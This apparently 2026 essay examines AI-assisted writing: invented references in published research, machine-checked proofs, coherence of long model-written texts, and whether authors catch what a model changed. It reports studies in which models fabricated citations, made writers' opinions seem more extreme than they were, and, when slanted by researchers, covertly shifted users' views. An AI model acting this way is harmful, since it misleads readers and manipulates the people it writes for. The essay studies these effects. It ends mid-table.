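Made-up references are easier to count than bad inferences, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. A model that writes a reference from memory produces likely surnames, a likely title and a likely journal, so the reference can look correct, down to the page numbers, even if the paper doesn't exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models that hallucinated, or made up, between 14% and 95% of the citations they generated.

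Some of these references reach print. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they found that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they checked, or about one in 24,000, were to nonexistent publications. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and in early 2026 (the audit covered the first seven weeks) one in 277. The automated check had 91% precision, so some of the references it flagged may be real.

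Invented references show a similar rise at computing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language-processing conferences and found nearly 300 with an invented reference. Half came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread over seven publications.

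Nobody knows exactly how many references are invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number from how much the share of references that can't be matched to any known work has risen since before language models, rather than by classifying each reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that estimate for 2025 as around 146,932 across four collections of papers, far above the count in the *Lancet* letter. A higher rate is expected because the collections include preprints that no journal has reviewed. But the method would also count references that are harder to match for other reasons, such as authors citing more web pages.

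Invented references remain rare in published papers, and not all of them come from language models. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as other sources. The much lower rate in published papers than in the test (14% to 95%) suggests that most authors find their own references, check what a model gives them, or use a tool that searches for real ones.

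If a paper cites an invented reference, its author can't have read the evidence cited, and if the paper was peer reviewed, the reviewers missed the problem too. It takes about a minute to confirm that a reference exists, but checking an inference takes longer and requires more knowledge, so bad inferences probably get through more often.

These audits also miss real sources that don't support the sentences citing them. If Dana's essay cited a real report on library hours for a claim about visitor numbers, which the report never mentions, the citation would still pass all of these searches.

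### Arguments that a program checks

Andrew Strominger, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, got clever-sounding answers from early versions of ChatGPT that didn't survive scrutiny. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he and his colleagues later made a significant discovery with a more powerful version. Fluent but unsound answers from one year's models are therefore poor evidence about the next year's models.

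The best evidence that models can produce valid arguments comes from proofs that a program checks. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so writing "clearly" in front of a step makes no difference. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model's hallucinations don't matter in this setting, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and force the model to try again.

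In September 2026 Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof of the theorem in 1995, but no one had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026 and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

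Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows that one version of it is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee of outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) writes that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

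In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They concluded that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

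The paragraph about Sunday opening uses evidence about visits to support a conclusion about people. That first test had the same kind of mismatch, though it was slight and the proof turned out to be good enough. A proof checker could expose the mismatch in the paragraph, but only after somebody had written down exactly what "library use" meant in each line.

Software has the same division of labour. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Verification like this used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says this work took a few weeks. According to the EconoTimes article, the proofs cover 239 entry points into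 the libraries and show that the test programs won't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, if the computer behaves as the researchers modelled it. They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove and choosing the assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the Yang–Mills committee found much the same.

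### Missing checks and missing premises

These results show that models can do more than imitate the sound of an argument, but we can infer less from them about how sound a model's first draft of an essay will be. A model working with a proof checker can fail many times before it succeeds, and the result doesn't show the failures. Dana gets a single attempt that nothing has checked. Even in mathematics, models can produce work faster than it gets checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half were unverified at the time.

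For an essay like Dana's, missing premises are a bigger problem than weak reasoning. A proof checker takes the axioms as given, but her argument depends on who is free on Sundays, which reasoning alone can't establish. The remaining inference is easy once the model has that fact, which has to come from Dana or a survey. If the fact is missing, a model that reasons well could still notice the gap and ask her, or write a weaker conclusion, but a request for a persuasive essay encourages neither.

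A model's ability matters for harder arguments and for long ones, which have to stay consistent over many pages. But for a short opinion piece, it is more useful to ask what information the model had and who checked the result than how capable the model was.

### Polish as a sign of thought

Polished prose used to take work, and an author who worked on the wording had many chances to notice that an argument didn't hold together. Readers could therefore treat polish as a rough sign that the author had thought the matter through. Let T mean that the author did so, and F that the text is fluent. By Bayes' rule,

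P(T | F) = P(F | T) P(T) / [P(F | T) P(T) + P(F | not T) P(not T)]

Suppose that before language models 80% of thought-through texts were fluent, and 20% of the others (all the numbers here are invented). A reader who starts from even odds and finds a text fluent should then be 80% confident that its author had thought it through:

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

Now suppose that nearly everyone has a model polish their text, so that 95% of thought-through texts are fluent and 90% of the others are too:

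0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The reader learns almost nothing from the polish. This happens without anyone thinking less than before, because the calculation still starts from even odds.

Language models may also change the odds that a text is well thought through, before a reader considers its fluency. People rarely spent an evening writing a polished essay on a subject they hadn't thought about, but now they can generate one in a minute. If only a quarter of the texts a reader comes across are thought through, she should be about 26% confident that a fluent one is.

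Stafiniak and Claude objected in reply to Mills that people write fluent nonsense too, and gave academic philosophy as an example. They are right, and the calculation allows for this, since the 20% in the first case are people who wrote well without having thought. The objection is strongest where that share was always high. Among practised speechwriters and advertisers, perhaps 80% of thought-through texts and 60% of the others were fluent before models arrived. Fluency then raised a reader's confidence that a text was thought through only from 50% to 57%, so a fall to 51% is a small loss. Fluency has lost much more of its value as evidence of thought in nurses' letters, students' essays and forum posts.

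Polished prose has never shown that an argument is sound. It was evidence of effort, but people have spent years writing elegant books about false theories. Readers who took good prose for good reasoning were already making a mistake, and language models have made its consequences worse.

Authors who think carefully but write clumsily gain from the change. Under the first set of numbers, they were a fifth of the people who had thought their subject through, and many of them were perhaps writing in a second language. A reader judging by polish alone would have been only 20% confident that any one of them had thought the subject through. With a model's help, their texts read like everyone else's, and the same reader would be 51% confident.

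## Whether models lose the thread of a long argument

Some critics of assisted writing say that language models lose the thread of a long text, meaning the line of argument in which each part builds on earlier parts and supports the conclusion. Dana's essay rests on one main inference, so a reader can keep the whole argument in mind. That is harder with a 30-page report, whose conclusion may depend on a definition from page 3 and a condition from page 6.

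In *For the love of God, learn to paragraph*, the essayist Hollis Robbins argues that a model starts a new paragraph because of nearby cues, such as a sentence that sounds like a conclusion, and doesn't track the structure of the whole argument. She compares good paragraphs to bricks that support the ones around them, and bullet points to pebbles piled up without bearing any weight.

In *10 Ways AI Is Ruining Your Students' Writing*, Wendy Belcher (2025), a professor of African literature at Princeton, complains that models vary even the noun for a paper's main subject. In an AI-assisted paper, the epic hero Sunjata becomes "the main character", then "the protagonist", then "the central figure", and the reader has to work out whether these are all the same person. Belcher says this is why so many of the AI-assisted papers she marks drift away from their main subject and end "somewhere else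 entirely".

Their explanations are weaker than their observations. Robbins points out that models learn to predict the next token, which rewards locally plausible text. But the next token often depends on text many pages back, as the murderer's name does in the last chapter of a detective story, so training also rewards a model for using distant material. She adds that a model writes a first draft with no revision. That is true of a chatbot that answers immediately, but many current models work out a plan before they answer. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools, can also reread and change what they wrote. Belcher blames the varied nouns on a "repetition penalty", an optional setting that makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. Writing classes also teach people to vary their words, as Belcher says, and models may have learned the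 habit from text those people wrote.

Both writers are reporting what they have noticed while reading. Belcher knows what her students' papers used to be like, which gives her observation some weight, but she can't see how a student put a particular paper together. A paper pasted together from four chatbot answers could wander even if each answer stayed on topic.

### Five ways to lose the thread

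The complaint covers several faults, and a model could have one without the others. Suppose the council asks Dana for a long report on library hours, and she has a model draft it. The draft could go wrong in any of these ways:

- It leaves its subject. The report starts with Sunday opening and ends by arguing that children should read more.
- It contradicts itself. Page 4 says that the library shuts at five on Saturdays, and page 19 says six.
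- It shifts the meaning of a term. When the report counts "shift workers", it means hospital staff who work on Saturdays. When it says how many people Sunday opening would help, it means everyone with irregular hours.
- It drops a condition. Page 6 says that Sunday opening would cost little if the library closed on Monday mornings. Page 15 keeps Monday mornings for a toddlers' group, and the conclusion still says that Sunday opening would cost little.
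- Its points don't build on one another. Exams, loneliness and parking each get a section, and nobody would notice if Dana shuffled them.

Contradictions are the easiest of these to count, because a checker can put the two passages side by side.

### Contradictions in long stories

The largest count of contradictions comes from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt gave a premise alone, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted both passages for each contradiction it found. In one example, a patient is Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

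The researchers divided the number of errors in each story by its length:

errors per 10,000 words = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

They then averaged this rate over all of a model's stories. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Roughly one error in | Average story length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 88,000 words | 9,050 words |
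| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 33,000 words | 5,584 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 19,000 words | 8,929 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.541 | 18,000 words | 3,724 words |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 15,000 words | 2,765 words |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 14,000 words | 1,241 words |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 7,700 words | 3,227 words |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 2,900 words | 1,442 words |

*Lost in Stories* concludes that most models still struggle with consistency. That describes the lowest-ranked models better than those at the top, where GPT-5 made about one error in a novel's length of text. Several models also wrote far less than the prompts asked for.

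The true rates are probably higher, because the judge misses some errors. To test it, the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 550 of them, and 88.4% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. If it does equally well on errors that models make unprompted, GPT-5's rate would be

0.113 × 0.884 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

or one error in about 55,000 words. The judge also can't tell a mistake from a deliberate puzzle, and in a thriller the patient with two names might be a clue.

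Two professional web novelists read the same 200 stories and found only 171 of the planted errors. They earned a dollar a story and finished within two days, so they can't have read very slowly, but most people don't read very slowly either. Readers who say that a long text is consistent may have missed its contradictions.

Most contradictions appeared around the middle of the stories. If models gradually lost track of what they had written, the errors should have clustered towards the end. The original fact typically appeared in the first quarter of a story, and conflicts about dates and times followed after an average of 30% of the story's length, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story.

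The researchers also looked for signs that a model was about to make an error. For two Qwen models, they measured the entropy of the next token,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each candidate token. H is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and 1 when it splits the probability equally between two. It was 12% higher than average in one model's erroneous passages and 19% higher in the other's. This could mean that the model picked a plausible closing time, for example, when the earlier pages should have settled it. But names, dates and numbers may be harder to predict than other words anyway, and most of the errors concern such details.

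### Longer stories and the rate of errors

In the same study, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length, so the rate per page stayed about the same. A text that states n facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts that could conflict, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 19,900 for 200. If every pair had the same chance of conflicting, a story twice as long would contain about four times as many contradictions, but these stories contained only about twice as many. Most pairs of facts are unrelated, so this doesn't prove that the models were keeping track of earlier facts, but it fits that explanation better than a steady decline in their ability to do so.

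Those models chose how much to write. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead set minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words for 20 of the same prompts, and used the same judge. The table compares the shortest and longest stories that the models wrote without extra help. The approximate error counts are calculated from the rates and story lengths.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words, 3,000-word stories | Errors per 10,000 words, 12,000-word stories | Errors in 20 short stories | Errors in 20 long stories |
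|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.39 | 0.41 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.66 | 10 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |

Seven of the nine models made errors at a lower rate in the longer stories, though every model made more errors in total. The counts are small. GPT-5, one of the seven, made two errors in the short stories and five in the long ones, which were nearly four times as long. *ConWriter* still treats length as a general risk, and points out that a few errors spread over a long story can produce a low rate. I would put little weight on the lower rate for any one model, but the table does not support the idea that errors generally become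 more frequent as a text gets longer.

The main purpose of *ConWriter* was to reduce these errors. Its program has a model write one scene at a time, keeps a record of characters, events and unresolved questions, and checks each scene against the record before going on. The program cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate from 1.07 to 0.13 at 3,000 words, and from 0.66 to 0.33 at 12,000. Without the record, the program's rate at 3,000 words was 0.75, so some of the errors seem to come from losing track of earlier material. When the program reported many errors to GPT-5, the model sometimes left them in, or fixed them and fell short of the required length.

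### From stories to arguments

*Lost in Stories* covers only fiction and explicitly leaves out academic writing. Some of its error types have counterparts in an argument, such as a quantity or name that changes. Another type, the abandoned plot element, resembles what Belcher calls a dead-end sentence. For example, one of her students wrote in a paper that Africa has some of the world's "most diverse" literature, but never mentioned diversity again.

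But the same error can do much more damage in an argument. If a character's eyes change colour, the rest of the story survives. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, a single bad step can bring down the conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten such steps, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A report that gives ten separate reasons is less vulnerable to an error than one that depends on a long chain of reasoning, because it can lose one reason and keep the other nine. An error rate that hardly matters in a novel or a list of reasons could therefore be serious in such a chain.

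The story judge would also miss a dropped condition. In Dana's report, no two sentences about Monday mornings contradict each other. A reader can find the fault only by comparing page 6, page 15 and the conclusion.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on long arguments. It covers "deep research" reports, which are long analyses that a model writes from material it gathers on the web. Trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight points, including whether the sections served a common argument, whether definitions and figures stayed compatible, and whether each passage followed from the last.

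The researchers then examined reports that often lost such comparisons and found three recurring faults. The reports made claims that were each plausible but couldn't all be true, moved smoothly between points without stating how one supported the next, and skipped a step in reaching their conclusions. These faults are close to what Robbins describes. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't count how often the faults occurred, and they compared models only with one another, so the study can't show whether people's reports are better.

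It does show that the question is hard to settle by reading. Agreement between annotators was 0.42 on whether a report was consistent with itself, and between 0.68 and 0.78 on the other seven points, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed even though they had been given specific passages to inspect.

To test model judges, the researchers damaged one aspect of a report at a time and asked various models to choose between the damaged and original versions. OpenAI's o3 was unusually prone to prefer the damaged version when the damage was to the link between evidence and conclusion, perhaps because it filled in the missing step itself. The judges also tended to favour versions with padding that added nothing to the argument. A high automated score for a long report is therefore weak evidence that its argument is coherent.

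### Drift, changing terms and flat structure

Whether a report stays on its subject seems to depend heavily on the system that writes it. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 reports from each of two research agents. Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, drifted from its instructions in 51 of its reports. Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7, but 80 of its reports included material that their sources didn't support.

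Yu and colleagues suggest that agents drift because the web pages they collect crowd out the original request. An agent that has read twenty pages about libraries might write up whatever was interesting in them. But their definition of drift also includes ignoring a constraint or a formatting instruction, so a report could stick to Sunday opening and still count as drifting because it lacked a table. The figure of 51 therefore overstates the share of reports that ended up on another subject if any of them broke only a formatting rule. GPT-5 also judged the reports, including those it had written.

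Belcher's varied nouns can also change what an argument claims. If a model replaces "shift workers" with "local employees" to avoid repeating itself, the sentence is about different people. No good figure exists for how often this happens. *TVIR* (2026), a test of agents that write illustrated reports, has a model count the contradictions in each report but tells it to ignore inconsistent terms unless they lead to a direct contradiction. Zhao and colleagues ask about definitions, but only as part of the consistency question on which their annotators agreed least.

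The evidence that models' points don't build on one another is indirect. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), a paper on detecting model text, divides texts into short units and links them in a tree by relations such as contrast, cause and elaboration. It reports that people build deeper trees, while models produce flatter ones that rely on elaboration and cause. A list of separate points would produce roughly this kind of flat tree. But the relations it associates with people include attribution and time order, which a text can score highly on by quoting sources and telling events in sequence, without arguing for anything.

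Short stories give a similar result. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment that compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models. People scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, which included how long characters stay in the story and how the topic changes, while the models scored between 0.32 and 0.45. With a more detailed prompt, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.46 and people scored 0.48. The stories are too short for a model to lose much of a thread, so the gap may reflect a difference in style.

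On the other hand, Kim and colleagues found that model essays follow a more regular order than human ones, moving from a claim through support to a proposal. A model that wandered at random couldn't keep to that order. But the order of the parts is weak evidence of how the reasons in the middle are connected, since each may support the claim separately and they could come in any order.

### What repeated edits do to a document

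An author working on a long report will usually ask for many edits, and each edit can damage the report. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a test that uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and crystallography.

The test relies on edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. For an original document s and a reconstruction ŝ after k interactions,

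reconstruction score = similarity(s, ŝ)

where 100% means that nothing of substance has changed. A separate program for each field works out the similarity. The one for recipes gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips, and ignores harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg for 200 g.

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. The table gives the average score, as a percentage, for six of the models.

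| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average. If Claude 4.6 Opus had kept the same share r of the document at every interaction, then

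r²⁰ = 0.731, so r ≈ 0.984

which is a loss of about 1.6% each time. An author checking a single edit could easily overlook a loss that small. In fact the early losses were larger, at about 2.9% per interaction over the first two and 0.8% over the last two. Had the early rate continued, only 55% would have remained after 20 interactions.

Even these averages misrepresent a typical document, because many edits did almost no harm and then one did a great deal. About half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs included at least one round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more, and such drops accounted for 86% of its total loss. When X-ray reports were repeatedly paraphrased, by contrast, certainty rose gradually.

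Each edit was a fresh session in which the model saw only the current files and the new instruction, so the losses also don't come from a model losing track of a long conversation. Damage from one edit carried over to the next because it was in the document.

The damage was worse in longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Edits that reorganised a whole document, by splitting, merging or sorting its contents into categories, did more harm than local changes to wording. Giving four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, though the setup was basic and a better one might have helped. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents editing office files have a similar weakness, often making a plausible local change while losing track of things like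 slide order or hidden spreadsheets.

The test shows that edits meant to preserve long documents can seriously damage them, and an argument in such a document would be exposed to the same risk. But the test doesn't measure damage to arguments. Most of the documents, such as ledgers, subtitles and crystal data, contain no argument. The score for a recipe drops if a tip goes missing, whether or not anything depends on the tip, while an argument can still hold after complete rewording or fail because a single "if" is missing. The round trips are also unusual, since few authors ask a model to take a report apart and put it back together ten times.

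### Large programs

Python code was the main exception in DELEGATE-52. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Large software projects provide the strongest evidence that models can track the structure of a long text. During 2026, programmers have used agents to rewrite very large programs, sometimes translating all the code into another programming language. A change in one file has to agree with definitions in many others, so an agent that could keep track of only the nearby code would soon fail. The same is true of Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

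Programmers have checks that most authors lack. When an agent rewrites a program, the old version shows what the new one should do, and the agent can run tests on both. If the results differ, it has a clue about where to look and can try again. Compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can run, catch another kind of fault. If one part of a program defines a value as a date and another part uses it as a price, many compilers will reject the code. A report that changes the meaning of "shift workers" between page 3 and page 20 has a similar fault, but there is no equivalent check to reject it.

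Tests can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the main DELEGATE-52 experiment did well on Python without running any. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can verify the results, and developers can use that verification in training. Code also has a rigid structure, which may make it easier to put back together. Success with software shows that models can keep a very long text consistent under good conditions, but not that they will do so in a report that nobody has tested.

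### Which of the claims stand

Models do contradict themselves in long texts, though in stories the better models rarely do. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that contradictions become more frequent as a text goes on. Some systems do stray from the subject, but the large difference between the two research agents suggests that this fault isn't inherent to language models.

Essays that models write by default plausibly tend to make points that don't build on one another. Zhao and colleagues found that smooth transitions hid weak links in the reports they examined, and the work on text structure also suggests this fault, but nobody has measured how much more common it is in models' arguments than in people's. There are no usable figures for shifted terms or dropped conditions. Those two faults may matter most in a long argument, because they can undermine the conclusion without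 making any two sentences openly conflict.

These results could be out of date for the strongest models. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 released 16 months apart, and the final score in DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Liao and colleagues tested on single paragraphs.

The risk to an author also depends on who built the argument. *Beyond the Final Actor* reports that a text keeps the underlying structure its original writer gave it, whether a model polishes a person's draft or someone disguises a model's draft as human. If Dana wrote the 30 pages herself and had a model polish them, the argument is probably still hers, though an edit may have altered a premise. If the model drafted them from a page of notes, she may never have followed the argument from beginning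 to end, and a break in it would surprise her as much as it would the council.

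## What an author must check before signing the text

If Dana signs a long report, the council can ask her about any page, including pages she only skimmed. To answer, she needs to know what each sentence claims and have a reason for believing it. Many authors probably just read the text through, change whatever they disagree with and approve the rest. That is enough only if people reliably notice when a sentence claims more than they believe.

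### Whether authors can tell what they endorse

Neel Nanda offered to stand by every line of his posts, which assumes that authors can tell what they endorse. A LessWrong moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and expected them to get worse at it as models become more persuasive. The moderators had found that highly rated users judged this better than new users, but were still wrong too often. Another moderator thought that more than 75% of users were wrong to give a model a significant role in their writing.

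Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describe a similar pattern in which low-effort generated posts open with a statement that the author substantially edited the text and endorses it (EA Forum, 2026).

This evidence is limited because moderators see only the post, not what its author thinks. A post can read like a chatbot's work and still match its author's views. Nanda had also linked four of his own posts, all written with substantial help from a model, and a moderator thought all four looked fine. The moderators' experience shows that a promise to endorse every line doesn't guarantee a good post, but it can't show how often the promise is false.

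The commenter who had found no gaps in his long series of dictated posts had read and approved the text and told other people that it was fine. He later changed his mind. In an update to the LessWrong thread, he said he had reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless", and was rewriting everything by hand. By the end he had replaced nearly every sentence. He mostly blamed his own review rather than the model. Because he already understood the argument, he hadn't noticed how much of the explanation was missing for anyone else.

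Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, tested approval on a much larger scale. They asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. Participants rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

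The writers changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their opinion to someone. In about half of those cases, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Readers who didn't know that a model was involved thought the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the model's version than in the other version, on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers had told the researchers that they didn't want a model to make them seem more extreme.

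Some writers may have been right that the model's version was closer to their opinion. A hesitant writer can understate a view she holds firmly, and apparent confidence rose most for people whose own paragraphs had sounded least confident. The writers were also paid participants giving opinions on randomly chosen proposals, and they faced no consequences if a sentence was too strong. People might well edit more before publishing under their own names.

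In a second experiment, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why people accept these texts. But a writer could believe a general warning and still not notice which of her sentences is too strong.

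A third experiment suggests that writers' preference for a text is a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers had the model write several versions and picked the one that a scoring program predicted would shift the writer's apparent position least. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the model's text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers like to seem clear and confident, and the more faithful versions seemed less so.

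### When the model changes the author's mind

An author can also agree with every sentence because writing with the model has changed her opinion. She can't detect this by rereading the text, since it now matches her opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose suggestions favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as people who saw no suggestions.

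Afterwards everyone answered a survey. Among people who had written alone, 35% answered that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable model. The researchers also report the shift as an effect size,

d = (average answer with suggestions − average answer without) / standard deviation

which came to 0.22, or about a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers. The critical model moved people the other way by 0.19. Few of them had noticed the slant. Only 10% of the people who already agreed with the model, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

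On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model.

The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, for fear that stating an opinion would make people stick to it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a follow-up in *Science Advances*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the second, the researchers dealt with this problem by recording opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms weeks before the writing task. People who wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the model's side, and people who wrote alone didn't move. Telling people about the slant before or straight after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

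In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, the shift in opinion was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. According to Dolan, it appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments can't account for the whole effect. People may infer what they think from what they write, but the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause.

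An author does nothing wrong by changing her mind while writing, and a good argument from a model can improve her opinion as a good book can. But she may not know that her opinion has changed. If a reader asks why she believes her conclusion, she will sincerely give the argument in the text, even if it was only part of what convinced her.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary chatbot. The researchers deliberately slanted all these models, the models are several generations old, and nobody has measured whether the shift lasts. Yet the slant may matter less than the fact that the model suggests a point before the author has written it. *Reactive Writers*, which used the same kind of slanted assistant, describes a participant who had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". An unslanted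 model can also suggest true points that the author did not intend to make. People in that study felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later.

Warnings didn't help in these experiments, but it might help an author to write and date a note of her opinion before using AI. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the *Science Advances* experiments, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the original idea is his. No experiment has tested whether this prevents the shift in opinion, but the author can compare her note with her later opinion and, if they differ, look for the reason.

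### Why a changed word is easy to approve

An author can miss a change in her text even when her opinion hasn't shifted, and how the model made the change may affect how easily she misses it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether it does, using language models as the checkers.

The test used 80 short English passages. In each one, Kaliutau changed one commitment: how certain a claim was (40 passages), how often or how widely it held (29), or how precise it was (11). For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent water". Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then reworded everything except the changed sentence, which it copied exactly. Four models judged whether each result preserved the original's meaning. The right answer was always no, since every passage contained a changed commitment.

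The judges saw each passage in three conditions. In the first, only the planted change differed from the original. In the second, the surrounding prose was also rewritten. In the third, the judges saw the same rewritten passages, but their instructions included a checklist covering every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and whether something was possible or necessary. They had to reject any change in certainty, even if the gist was the same. The table gives the number of wrong approvals out of the usable verdicts.

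| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding prose rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
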